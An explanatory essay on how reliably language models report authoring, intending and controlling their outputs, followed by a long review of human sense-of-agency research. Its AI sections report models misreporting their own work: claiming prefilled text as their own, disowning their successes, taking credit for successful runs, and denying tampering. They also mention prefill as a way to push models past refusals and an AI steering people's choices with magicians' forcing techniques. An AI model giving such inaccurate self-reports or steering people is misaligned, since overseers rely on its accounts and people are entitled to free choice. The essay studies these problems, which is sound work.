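# How reliable are language models' reports of controlling their own behaviour?

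## What a model claims when it says it meant to do something

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do the software agents that write code or send email for their users. All of them make statements about their own conduct, such as that they meant an answer, picked one option over another, finished a task, or could have acted differently. These statements are reports of control. People who supervise AI systems have a use for them because asking a model what it did and why is much easier than finding out by other means. Checking whether a report is true doesn't require settling whether the model feels anything when it gives one.

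In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Claude's developer Anthropic, showed Claude models an ordinary sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. The reply in the conversation was an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically answered that it was an accident.

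The model correctly denied having planned the word. But by calling it an accident, the model implied that it had said the word itself, when Lindsey had put it into the model's side of the conversation.

A model's report that it meant to do something combines three claims that need separate checks: authorship ("I produced this"), intent ("I planned it beforehand") and control ("I could have done otherwise", or "I can do otherwise next time"). People usually experience the three together, as part of what psychologists call the sense of agency, the feeling or judgement of having caused an action and its effects. In a language model, one claim can easily be true when the others are false, because of the way the model produces text.

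### How a model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. For a text of *t* tokens, the basic step, as *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) gives it, is

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(h_t W_{out} + b_{out})$$

Here $h_t$ is a long list of numbers that the model has computed at the latest token. $W_{out}$ and $b_{out}$, whose values were set in training, turn that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats this until it samples a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

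Drawing a token is a separate step from scoring the candidates, and whoever runs the model can adjust it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, lists the usual settings: always taking the top token, sharpening or flattening the probabilities, or restricting the draw to the most likely candidates. Unless it is set to always take the top token, a model will sometimes produce a token that its scores made unlikely.

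A model computes its scores for the next token from internal numbers called activations. At each token position, it keeps a list of these numbers, which each layer reads and updates in turn. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models, the list encodes little more than the current token at the first layer and yields the scores for the next token by the last. The model also caches intermediate results from every earlier position and uses them for each new token, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Information flows only forward through the text, so later text cannot change what the model computed at earlier positions.

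In a LessWrong discussion of *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, one reader asked how a model's earlier activations could matter if it rereads the whole conversation at every turn. The answer was that the model redoes the computation at each earlier token when it rereads, and later tokens draw on that computation as well as on the words. If the text has not changed, the recomputed activations should be practically the same as the originals.

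Training on raw text produces a model that can continue a document in any voice. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions as a particular character, usually called the Assistant. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-training typically trains only the Assistant's side of the dialogue, and that it may select outputs for task performance or human approval instead of likeness to existing text. The "I" in "I meant to say that" therefore belongs to a character, and developers have shaped how that character speaks, including how it speaks about itself.

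Other people can also write the Assistant's lines. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation that each request carries the earlier turns of the conversation, and that the caller may supply the Assistant's turns as well as the user's. If the last message is an unfinished Assistant message, the model continues it as if it had written the beginning itself. Text supplied this way is called prefill. (Engineers also use "prefilling" for a model's first pass over a prompt, which is a different thing.) In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic recommended prefill for skipping preambles, forcing a data format and keeping a role-play character consistent. People also use it to push models into giving answers they would otherwise refuse.

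Some newer models reject unfinished Assistant messages. The developer ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that Claude 4.6 had dropped support for them without notice. But a caller can still invent a complete earlier reply. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of inserted text: a fabricated past answer, the first 25 or so words of a current answer, and a passage of the model's private reasoning cut off mid-sentence.

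### What would make each claim true

A model's claim that it wrote something is true if its own scoring and sampling produced the tokens in question. A checker can compare the claim with the transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results in a session. This is often enough for actions, since the transcript shows whether an agent that claims to have run a test made the call. Text is harder to check because a word the caller prefilled carries the same Assistant label as one the model sampled, so the checker also needs a log of what the caller sent and what the model returned. The company running the model can keep such a log, but the model has access only to the labels.

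A model's claim that it meant to produce an output is true if, before it began the answer or the relevant part of it, the model had an internal state that represented the output and helped cause it. If the state could arise later, every word would count as intended, because some activations always precede a token and produce its score. Researchers can look for the state in the model's activations, but according to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, they also need evidence that the pattern they find helps cause the answer and doesn't merely accompany it, and that the model uses the same pattern in different contexts.

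One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes close to the ideal. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", they could read "Soccer" in its activations. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". Across many such swaps, in categories from animals to countries, the substitute was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials. This is good evidence that the pattern caused the answer, although the answer was a single word and the researchers read the pattern only a moment before the model produced it.

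Repeated trials can hint at intent over a longer stretch. G. and Lindsey gave models open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", fifty times each. In all eight subject areas, the model returned to the same topic much more consistently after post-training than before. The topic was apparently settled before the reply began. The counts don't identify the state that settled it, so they support the claim of intent but don't establish it.

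A model can write a word it did not plan, for example when sampling draws a token to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand. It can also plan a word that someone else then supplies, by prefilling exactly what the model was about to produce. In that case the plan did not cause the word to appear, so the claims that the model wrote the word and that it meant to are both false, even though "yes, I meant that" would sound natural.

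Establishing control takes repeated trials, but rerunning the same prompt, the obvious way to get them, is the wrong test. The words often differ between runs, so in some sense the model could have done otherwise. Keshet argues that this variation is only random selection from a learned distribution and amounts to neither choice nor authorship. Keshet seems clearly right on this narrow point, because the variation largely disappears when the sampler always takes the top token, even though the model itself is unchanged.

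A more useful test is whether the output would have changed if the model had received a different instruction or reason. A researcher can run a prompt many times with and without a request to avoid a certain phrase, then compare how often the phrase appears. A model that drops the phrase when asked has control over it in a sense that matters to an overseer, even if its sampler is fully deterministic.

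Keshet would not call that agency. He argues that an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself and the capacity to take its actions as its own, and that models built on today's standard architecture have neither. His conclusion is about moral responsibility, which trials cannot establish or refute, and it does not rule out the weaker claim that a model controls its behaviour. Part of his argument is also out of date. He describes training as next-token prediction without sampling, which fits the first stage, but reinforcement learning in post-training scores responses that the model has sampled.

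### Why a correct answer proves little

If the sentence in Lindsey's exchange were about a clock on a wall, the model could arrive at "that was an accident" in three ways. It could reread the transcript and notice, as any other reader would, that "bread" doesn't fit a sentence about a clock. It could guess, hardly looking at the word, because people seldom ask "did you mean to say that?" about a reply that was fine, and an apology is the usual response. Or it could consult an earlier internal state, in which "time" scored high and "bread" did not. All three can produce the same answer, but only the third makes that answer a reading of the model's own prior state.

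Lindsey notes that a model reporting what it meant to say might work out what it would have said, look up what it had been about to say, or do something in between. His test for a grounded report is whether a different internal state would have produced a different report. A model that accurately describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" still fails this test if it is only repeating what it learned in training.

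Conversation alone can't separate the routes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) goes further, arguing that behavioural evidence of any kind is insufficient for strong claims about introspection. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when they found that their testing software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a reason for its verdict on who had written the messages, and its verdicts shifted when the researchers removed the tags. Claude had correctly denied writing the messages at least partly because it noticed the tags.

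When a model reports on an earlier turn, it can draw on its stored activations as well as the transcript. A commenter on the LessWrong post *There is no one there* left out these activations when comparing a model to a person who wakes with no memory of yesterday and learns from a transcript that they had thought of a number. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers altered only a model's activations for an earlier turn, and its later answers changed. But this stored information may not reach the model's report. *Latent Introspection* also found that the same model kept denying in its replies that anyone had tampered with it, even though its activations carried a clear signal that someone had.

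### Two ways to be wrong

A model can misreport its control by claiming something it did not do or by denying something it did. A test that counts only one of these errors will mislead. For example, if a test counts only false claims, a model that always answers "not me" gets a perfect score despite being wrong about everything it did.

Wang and colleagues measured how often models disown their own text and how often they claim text that someone else inserted. In one test they found mild preferences that a model held steadily, such as independent games over blockbusters, and inserted text that argued for the opposite. They then asked the model whether someone else had supplied any of its earlier content. Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned its own text, but it recognised only 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on the form of prefill, and claimed the rest. These rates depend heavily on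 the question. Under the most favourable prompting, the same model caught 95 percent of the inserted reasoning, but warning models in advance about prefills also made them more likely to disown their own text.

Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, made the opposite error. When shown records of software repair work, it answered "not me" almost regardless of who had done the work, and so disowned most of its own successes. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful runs than failed ones, which looks more like taking credit than recognising their own work.

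A model's behaviour can also contradict its reports. In about a quarter of the trials with inserted reasoning or an invented past answer, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the position it had been given but, when asked, said the text was its own.

Reports of intent and control can be wrong in the same two ways. A model may claim to have planned a word that random sampling happened to produce, or say that it cannot stop a habit that it drops as soon as someone asks it to.

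Researchers disagree about what usually produces these reports. On one view, models at least sometimes consult stored intentions, comparing the text in their turn with what their earlier activations had prepared. On another, they reconstruct their reasons afterwards from the visible text and general knowledge, much as an outside observer would. On a third, the Assistant tends to say whatever post-training has rewarded it for saying about itself, whether or not it is true.

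## How people judge that an action was theirs

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. When someone says "I did that", they might be relying on signals inside the system that moves the body, or inferring it from evidence as an onlooker could. According to *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, researchers traditionally treated these as rival theories until experiments found signs of both. The sense of agency is also fallible. Haggard (2026) points out in *Sense of Agency* that people sometimes feel they did something they did not do, and sometimes do something without feeling responsible for the result.

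### Comparing the prediction with the result

The theory based on bodily signals, the comparator model, grew out of a puzzle about vision. Whenever the eyes move, the image on the retina shifts, yet the world seems to stay still. Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain predicts this shift from its own command to the eye muscles and subtracts the prediction from the incoming signal before the person becomes aware of it.

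The comparator model applies the same idea to action in general. When someone reaches for a cup, it describes five steps:

1. The brain sends a motor command to the muscles of the arm.
2. It also sends a copy of the command, the efference copy, to an internal model of the arm.
3. From the copy, the internal model predicts the path of the arm and the resulting sensations.
4. Signals arrive from the eyes, skin and joints about what the arm actually did.
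5. The brain subtracts one from the other. If the difference, called the prediction error, is zero, the person experiences the movement as their own. If it is large, they attribute the movement to something else.

A touch that people give themselves feels weaker than the same touch from outside, as it should if the brain cancels the sensations it predicts. How much weaker it feels depends on how well the prediction matches the sensation. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert in which people used one hand to move a robotic arm, and a second robotic arm reproduced the movement on their other palm. The touch felt stronger as the mismatch in time or space between the movement and the touch grew, even though the participants always produced the touch themselves.

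The model could also explain delusions of control, in which people with schizophrenia feel that someone else is moving their body. If the internal prediction is faulty, their own movements will keep surprising them, as another person's would. In 1989 Frith and Done had patients play a video game without seeing the results of their movements, so they had to rely on internal signals to correct mistakes. Patients with delusions of control corrected fewer errors than other patients. Later studies reviewed in *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) found that patients who predicted the results of their actions less precisely had more severe delusions.

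A faulty prediction can't be the whole explanation, though. Synofzik and his co-authors note that patients often blame a specific agent, such as a neighbour or the devil, and do so only at certain times. The delusions also tend to involve emotionally or morally serious acts, such as hurting someone, and rarely involve routine ones, such as brushing one's teeth, whereas a general fault in predicting movement should affect both equally.

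The model has a more basic gap. When an action goes exactly as predicted, the comparison yields zero, and Haggard asks how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. A person who correctly expects the sun to set has no prediction error either, and doesn't feel responsible for the sunset. Someone defending the model can reply that the prediction has to come from a motor command, but then the experience depends partly on the command, not only on the match.

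Veillette, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Overlapping Cortical Substrate of Biomechanical Control and Subjective Agency*, make the related criticism that errors can explain why people lose the feeling of agency, but not why they have it in the first place. To look for what produces the feeling, they scanned participants' brains while electrically stimulating a forearm muscle so that a finger pressed a button just before the participant would have pressed it. By adjusting the timing, they got participants to claim about half of the presses as their own, although the stimulator had caused nearly all of them.

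Activity in certain small patches of the brain predicted which presses a participant would claim as their own. In an earlier session, activity in those patches had resembled the workings of a simulated controller for a hand. This fits Veillette and colleagues' hypothesis that people feel agency as long as the brain has a way to produce the movement in the current situation, even if the result is slightly off. But they scanned only four people and had to drop one before this test.

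### Inferring agency from a thought

The psychologist Daniel Wegner looked for the positive evidence outside the motor system. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), he and Wheatley proposed that people feel they willed an act when they interpret their own thought as its cause, just as they infer that one billiard ball made another move. Wegner and Wheatley imagine someone watching a tree on a windless day who thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and then it does. After this had happened a few times, the person would start to feel that they were moving the branch.

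The inference depends on three cues. The first is priority, meaning that the thought comes shortly before the act. Wegner and Wheatley estimate that the longest effective gap is somewhere between 3 and 30 seconds. The lower figure is roughly how long the mind stays on one thing before wandering, and the upper is the limit of short-term memory without rehearsal. On this view, even a careful plan adds little to the feeling of having willed an act unless the plan comes back to mind just before it.

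The thought must also match the act, a cue called consistency. Dowsers, who search for water with a forked stick, tend to feel that the stick moves by itself. Their wrists are moving it, but small wrist movements make the stick swing in ways that are hard to predict, so the dowsers can't recall a thought that matches what they see.

The last cue is exclusivity, the absence of any other visible cause. Wegner and Fuller asked students to answer easy yes-or-no questions on behalf of a partner whose fingers rested on theirs. The students were to sense the partner's answers through unconscious muscle movements, but the partner could not hear the questions and made no relevant movements. The students still answered 87 percent correctly, so the answers must have been their own, but they credited the partner with 37 percent of the influence.

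Under this theory, the thought need not cause the act. An unconscious process might produce both, and the person would feel the same. To show that the feeling can arise even when the thought doesn't cause the act, Wegner and Wheatley needed to give people a thought just before someone else acted.

In the "I Spy" study, each of 51 students sat opposite a partner secretly working for the experimenters. They both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys. Each time they had moved it for about 30 seconds, music cued them to stop. Each then rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100). The students also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction.

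On four of the trials, the partner followed hidden instructions to stop the cursor on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students rated the stop as more intentional when they heard the name 5 seconds or 1 second before it than when they heard it earlier or afterwards. Their ratings for the 5-second and 1-second timings were close to 56, the average for stops that the partner had left to them.

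The result supports the priority cue, but not strongly. The partner often failed to force the stop, so there were only 27 to 40 ratings for each timing, and eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. The average rating for forced stops was also 52 overall, so students claimed a good deal of intention even when the word came at the wrong time. Since they had their own fingers on the board, a student who gave a rating of 52 may reasonably have meant that the two of them had made the stop together.

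Wegner and Wheatley checked whether hearing a toy named led the students to move the cursor towards it. On trials where the partner left the stop to the student, the cursor stopped 7.6 centimetres from a toy when the student had just heard it named, and 7.8 centimetres from it when the word referred to nothing in the picture. The difference was not statistically significant, so the students probably did not steer the forced stops, although they were still taking part in the movement.

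*Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) largely removed this problem in its "helping hands" study. Each participant faced a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock, while a helper standing out of view behind them reached forward through the sleeves. In the mirror, the helper's gloved hands appeared where the participant's own should have been. The helper followed recorded instructions, such as to wave or make the OK sign, which some participants also heard. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had controlled and willed the movements, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

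In the first experiment, the 16 participants who heard the instructions gave an average rating of 3.00, against 2.05 for the 17 who heard nothing. The second experiment, with 137 students, added a group who heard instructions that did not match the movements. This group's average was 1.77, about the same as the 1.74 of those who heard nothing, while those who heard matching instructions averaged 2.46. So the content of the instructions mattered, as we would expect if people use consistency as a cue.

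The second experiment also measured the electrical conductance of participants' skin, which rises with arousal and is harder to fake than a rating. The helper snapped a rubber band against their own wrist before and after the session. Only participants who had heard correct instructions reacted as strongly to the second snap as to the first. But the size of the reaction was not related to how much control people reported, so it may reflect empathy with the hands rather than a sense of moving them.

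A third experiment, with 123 students, varied the timing of the instructions and what the participants did with their own hands.

| What the participant heard and did | Participants | Average control rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 21 | 1.82 |
| Instructions 3 seconds after the helper heard them | 21 | 1.71 |
| Instructions at the same time as the helper | 21 | 2.02 |
| Instructions 3 seconds before the helper heard them | 22 | 2.55 |
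| Instructions at the same time, while slightly copying the movements | 18 | 2.87 |
| Instructions at the same time, while tapping their legs | 20 | 2.32 |

Wegner and colleagues found that the four groups that heard the instructions in time rated their control clearly higher than the two that did not, at 2.47 against 1.76. Late instructions did not raise the rating, as the priority cue predicts. Hearing the instructions at the same time as the helper had raised it in the first two experiments, but here the increase was only 0.2 when participants kept still. Every average was also well below 4, the middle of the scale, so participants felt slight control over the hands at most and did not come to believe that they controlled them.

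Even a small effect is hard to explain with the comparator model, because the participants had sent no command to the hands they were watching. Some may have made tiny matching movements under the smock. Leg-tapping should have disrupted these movements, yet the instructions still seemed to produce the effect in participants who tapped, though that comparison narrowly missed statistical significance. Synofzik and colleagues conclude that an experience of agency does not require comparing prediction with result.

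They also object to Wegner's theory that people infer after the event that an action was theirs. Such an inference would come too late to keep the visual world steady while a person moves. It would also seem to require concepts, yet crickets, which presumably have none, can distinguish sounds they make from sounds made by others.

### Weighing the cues by their reliability

Since each theory accounts for findings that the other can't, the obvious move is to combine them. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow a rule from research on perception. People who judge the size of an object by both sight and touch give more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the time. Moore and Fletcher suggest that the brain treats cues to agency in the same way:

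$$\hat{S} = \sum_i w_i S_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

$S_i$ is the answer that cue $i$ points to, and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance, which measures how much the cue fluctuates when nothing relevant has changed. A cue with low variance gets a large weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a person judges a movement on a scale from 0 ("certainly not mine") to 100 ("certainly mine"). Their motor signals give an estimate of 20, with a variance of 100, while an instruction they have just overheard gives an estimate of 80, with a variance of 400. The inverse variances are 0.01 and 0.0025, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32, and the person leans towards "not mine". If noise raises the variance of the motor signals to 1,600, the weights swap. The combined estimate becomes 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68, and the person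 leans towards "mine".

Several experiments show this pattern. Moore, Wegner and Haggard found that hints about an upcoming effect influenced people more when their movement was passive than when it was voluntary. In an experiment by Gentsch and others, people pressed a key and saw an arrow. Hints about the arrow affected their judgement of how strongly the key press had caused it when they could predict its direction only half the time, but not when they could predict it three times out of four. A study of people with schizophrenia found that their internal information about their own movements was about twice as variable as other people's, and that what they saw influenced their judgements about twice as much.

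Desmurget and others electrically stimulated seven patients' brains during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal lobe, patients felt an intention to move, and with a stronger current they reported that they had moved when they had not. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients move without noticing it. Moore and Fletcher argue that neither older theory can explain the imaginary movements, since there was no result to compare with a prediction and no act for a thought to match. On their account, the intention was enough to make patients believe they had moved because they could not see their bodies and had little other evidence.

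In a fuller version of the theory, the judgement also depends on a prior, which is what the person believed before any cue arrived. For example, people sitting around a table at Victorian séances felt it move and attributed the movement to spirits. Michael Faraday placed force sensors between their hands and the table and found that the sitters were pushing it.

Cue integration is now the standard way to reconcile the older theories, and recent reviews such as *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* present it that way. As a quantitative theory, it had little direct support when Moore and Fletcher proposed it, and they acknowledged that nobody had independently varied the reliability of two agency cues, as researchers had done with sight and touch. The formula also assumes that all the cues estimate the same quantity in the same units. That is reasonable when sight and touch both estimate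 the width of a block, but much less clearly so when the cues are a motor signal and an overheard word. And unless researchers measure each variance separately, they can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that one cue must have been more reliable. *How aging shapes our sense of agency*, for instance, attributes older people's weaker sense of agency to a lower reliance on what they see and hear, which is a plausible interpretation of the result but doesn't test the formula.

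### Feeling and judgement

Part of the disagreement arises because "sense of agency" covers two things, which Synofzik and colleagues separate. The feeling of agency is an automatic experience of being the one acting, and requires no concepts or reflection. The judgement of agency is a belief about who acted, based on both that feeling and background knowledge, such as the fact that nobody else was in the room. The comparator model is better suited to explaining the feeling, and Wegner's theory to explaining the judgement.

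Experimenters can study people's judgements by asking them, "Did you do that?" Haggard observes that the question sounds bizarre when nobody else could have done it, and that people rarely make such judgements explicitly outside law courts. Lindsey's question to Claude about the word "bread" was odd in the same way.

People's general beliefs about their own agency are even further removed from the feeling of control. Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum (2024), in *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, asked 195 people to identify which of two moving dots they were partly steering with a mouse, and to rate their confidence each time. Those who were worse at detecting their own control tended to agree more with negative statements about their agency in general. But this link almost vanished once the researchers accounted for how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.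 People's beliefs about their own control may therefore depend less on how often they detect it than on how well they can tell when they are right.

### What intentional binding measures

People feel agency without reflecting on it, so researchers have looked for ways to measure the feeling without asking about it. The most widely used measure is intentional binding, a distortion in how people perceive time. In the original experiment, participants watched a clock hand go round and pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone sounded 250 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. They placed the press slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than in trials where either occurred alone, so the interval between them seemed shorter than it was. This shortening did not occur when the movement was passive.

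Binding seems to involve both prediction and reconstruction. Haggard describes an experiment in which the tone followed the key press on only some trials. When the tone was likely, people judged that they had pressed the key later than they had, even on trials where no tone came, so they must have been predicting it. When the tone was less likely, they made this error only after hearing the tone, so it had changed how they perceived a press they had already made.

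If binding measures the feeling of agency, people can judge that they caused something without feeling that they did. In an experiment in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. The 47 participants in the analysis underestimated the interval between their key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds, but did not underestimate the interval between the voice and the character's movement. They still mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction themselves.

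Didion and colleagues conclude that people don't feel agency over the final outcome of an instruction to a computer, even when they judge that they caused it. However, the second interval began with the computer's voice rather than an action by the participant. A sense of having caused the movement would not obviously shorten that interval, so the lack of shortening is weak evidence that participants didn't feel agency.

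The larger problem is that binding may not measure agency at all. Toida cites findings that binding also occurs when a mechanical event causes the effect, and that it does not always differ between voluntary and passive movements. Synofzik and colleagues had already suggested that it might reflect a belief in causation in general. But Haggard cites evidence that binding is weaker when people act under coercion, and weaker for actions they watch than for their own. Binding clearly responds to something about voluntary action, but a shortened interval alone does not show that a person felt like the agent.

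Binding also doesn't show whether people feel that a choice was theirs. Some studies found that having a choice changes people's ratings of their agency without changing binding, while others found that having more options strengthens binding. Toida argues that binding concerns the link between an act and its effect, and that the link between a person and their choice needs separate study. His main example is forcing, in which magicians steer a spectator towards a particular card or outcome while the spectator still feels free.

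Magicians can intervene at different points in a spectator's choice. In the position force, they place one card where the spectator is more likely to take it. The spectator does compare the cards and reach for one, so they are right to say they chose it, but they would be wrong to add that nobody influenced the choice. In the criss-cross force, the spectator cuts the deck anywhere they like, but the cut doesn't affect which card the magician reveals. Many spectators don't notice this and feel that they controlled the outcome. In equivoque, the magician asks the spectator to pick an item and decides only afterwards whether the pick meant keeping that item or discarding it. Spectators still report a sense of choice, much as people do in choice blindness experiments, where someone secretly swaps the option they chose for another.

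The same techniques work in conversation. Toida cites a 2026 study by Wen and others in which an AI system used forcing to steer participants towards a target set in advance, and they still reported relatively high agency. Toida calls the link between a person and their choice "authorship binding", but he offers no new way to measure it, so researchers still have to ask spectators whether a choice felt like their own.

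## When people's sense of control is wrong

People sometimes feel in control when they aren't, as when a spectator feels free while a magician steers their choice. They also make the opposite error, acting without feeling that they are acting. Daniel Wegner called the first error an illusion of control and actions of the second kind automatisms, according to *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, the Association for Psychological Science's report of a lecture he gave.

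### Acting without the feeling

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak, often a child with autism, while that person points to letters on a keyboard. Children who had never spoken seemed to produce whole sentences this way, and the helpers believed they were only steadying the hand. Researchers can check who is writing by showing the child something the helper hasn't seen.

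Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, tested all 11 children who used the method at two Finnish schools. The children had used it for one to three years, and school staff judged from what they typed that six of them had normal or superior intelligence. When the researchers asked one boy why he didn't type with everyone, he answered faultlessly that not everyone could do it and that he wanted to be sure people understood him correctly.

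When the helper knew what the child had seen, the typed answer was correct 81 times out of 100. When the helper didn't know, only 3 answers out of 190 were partly correct or better. The typed answers contained the helpers' information instead. In one test, the child saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit while the helper saw only the word "sleeps". Three of the children typed that a girl was sleeping, and none mentioned a rabbit. The boy who wanted people to understand him typed "gåujy" when his helper's eyes were closed, although he could write his own name with a pen.

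The helpers don't seem to have been lying. Saloviita and colleagues saw no attempts to cheat, and they cite reports that helpers are surprised by evidence that they wrote the messages themselves. The method still has defenders. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (Faure, Legou and Gepner, 2021) offers movement measurements from a single case in its favour, but acknowledges that most controlled tests had failed to confirm that the disabled person was the author. *MAHA's treatments for autism* (Allen, 2026) reports that campaigners in the United States want public money for a similar method, assisted spelling, although leading professional organisations don't believe it works.

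This error is easy to produce. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, 40 college students learned facilitated communication from a commercial training video, then used it to help a woman who was secretly working with the researchers and pretending to be disabled. Eighty-nine percent produced answers that matched information they had received themselves, most of which she did not know. All of them gave her at least some of the credit for the answers, and most gave her all of it. Telling students about the controversy over the method made no difference.

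For this to happen, the helper has to supply the answer without meaning to and then attribute it to someone else. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, studied these steps separately. They first asked 64 students, working alone, to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students got 82 percent of the easy questions right, against 54 percent of the hard ones. In a second experiment, offering a $50 prize for the most random answers did not reduce the number of correct ones, but it led students to underestimate how many they had got right.

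For the other step, they used the task in which students answered for a partner who could not hear the questions. The influence students credited to their partner had no clear relation to how many easy questions they got right, but it correlated strongly (0.80) with how far they believed that facilitated communication works. This suggests that the students relied on their beliefs about who could have been answering. However, there were only 19 students, and they stated their beliefs afterwards, so crediting the partner with influence could also have strengthened their belief in facilitated communication.

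The students' error was also smaller than it looks. Half of the 50 questions were about the partner's life, such as whether she was a vegetarian, so a student who guessed from the partner's appearance could fairly say that the partner had influenced the answer. The Finnish tests are better evidence because the helpers attributed whole sentences of their own to a child.

### Feeling control over chance

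The standard evidence for the opposite error comes from a lottery experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. Some participants chose their own ticket and others were given one, and Langer later offered to buy the tickets back. According to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024), those who had chosen were twice as likely to refuse to sell and asked for much more money, $8.67 against $1.96. All the tickets were equally likely to win, so Langer concluded that choosing had given people an illusion of control.

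But people can ask a high price for a ticket without expecting it to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that the tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people may simply have liked the one they picked. Ticket holders may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had chosen and it won.

Even asking people directly about their chances can mislead. Suppose 30 out of 90 people believe the middle of three tickets is lucky. If everyone chooses a ticket, all 30 will take the middle one and feel optimistic. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of the 30 will get the middle one. The choosers will seem more confident on average, even though choosing did not change anyone's beliefs about the tickets.

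Klusowski and colleagues expected to confirm Langer's effect, but after 17 experiments with 10,825 people they concluded that choice does not seem to cause an illusion of control. In one lottery, people who picked their own numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 out of 9, and people who received random numbers rated it at 5.45. In another, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50. Choice did make people more optimistic when it really improved their odds, so the measures were sensitive enough to detect an effect.

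In the last experiment, a computer put a $1 prize in one of three boxes at random, and participants estimated each box's chance of containing it. Monson and colleagues repeated this with about five times as many people. The table gives the share of participants who did not rate the boxes as equally likely to contain the prize.

| When participants gave their estimates | Klusowski and colleagues (598 people) | Monson and colleagues (3,064 people) |
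|---|---|---|
| After choosing a box | 19% | 22.0% |
| After receiving a random box | 36% | 22.2% |
| Before either | 24% | 20.7% |

About a fifth of the people in the larger study held an irrational belief about the boxes, but choosing a box did not make such beliefs more common. People who scored higher on superstition or problem gambling were more likely to hold them.

Much earlier, in a 1995 article, Kühberger and others had reported trying four times to replicate Langer's finding and a related one, and failing each time. A 2015 blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control*, quotes the article. In *Click'n'Roll*, the economists Filippin and Crosetto separated control over which lottery to play from control over how the uncertainty is resolved, and found no illusion of control.

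*Let me take the wheel*, a card-guessing study with 78 participants, gives Langer more support. Participants were more confident on trials where they exercised some irrelevant control over the game than on trials where they had no opportunity to. Some paid for the opportunity. However, participants were more likely to take control when they already felt confident, especially if it cost money. At least part of the link may therefore exist because confidence leads people to take control, as it does for the people who believe in the middle ticket. Participants who paid more often gave higher ratings of their control in a separate task but did not show significantly more intentional binding, so the illusion may affect their judgement of agency more than their feeling of it.

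People more clearly claim control they lack when they act repeatedly and sometimes get what they want. In experiments going back to the 1960s, participants pressed buttons to try to make a "Score" light come on. Their estimates of their own control followed how often the light came on and were unrelated to how much control they had. Participants confidently reported some control even when the buttons did nothing. In 2003, Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and others gave City of London traders a similar task, in which three keys had no effect on a moving graph. The traders who thought they had done best at raising the line tended to earn less in their jobs and to be rated worse at managing risk.

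"Illusion" may be too strong a word for this, because people also tend to underestimate their control when they have a lot of it. Someone who can't tell how much control they have may sensibly answer near the middle of the scale, which will be too high if they have none and too low if they have complete control. Such errors come from poor measurement and don't require a general wish to feel in charge.

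### Explaining a choice by a plausible theory

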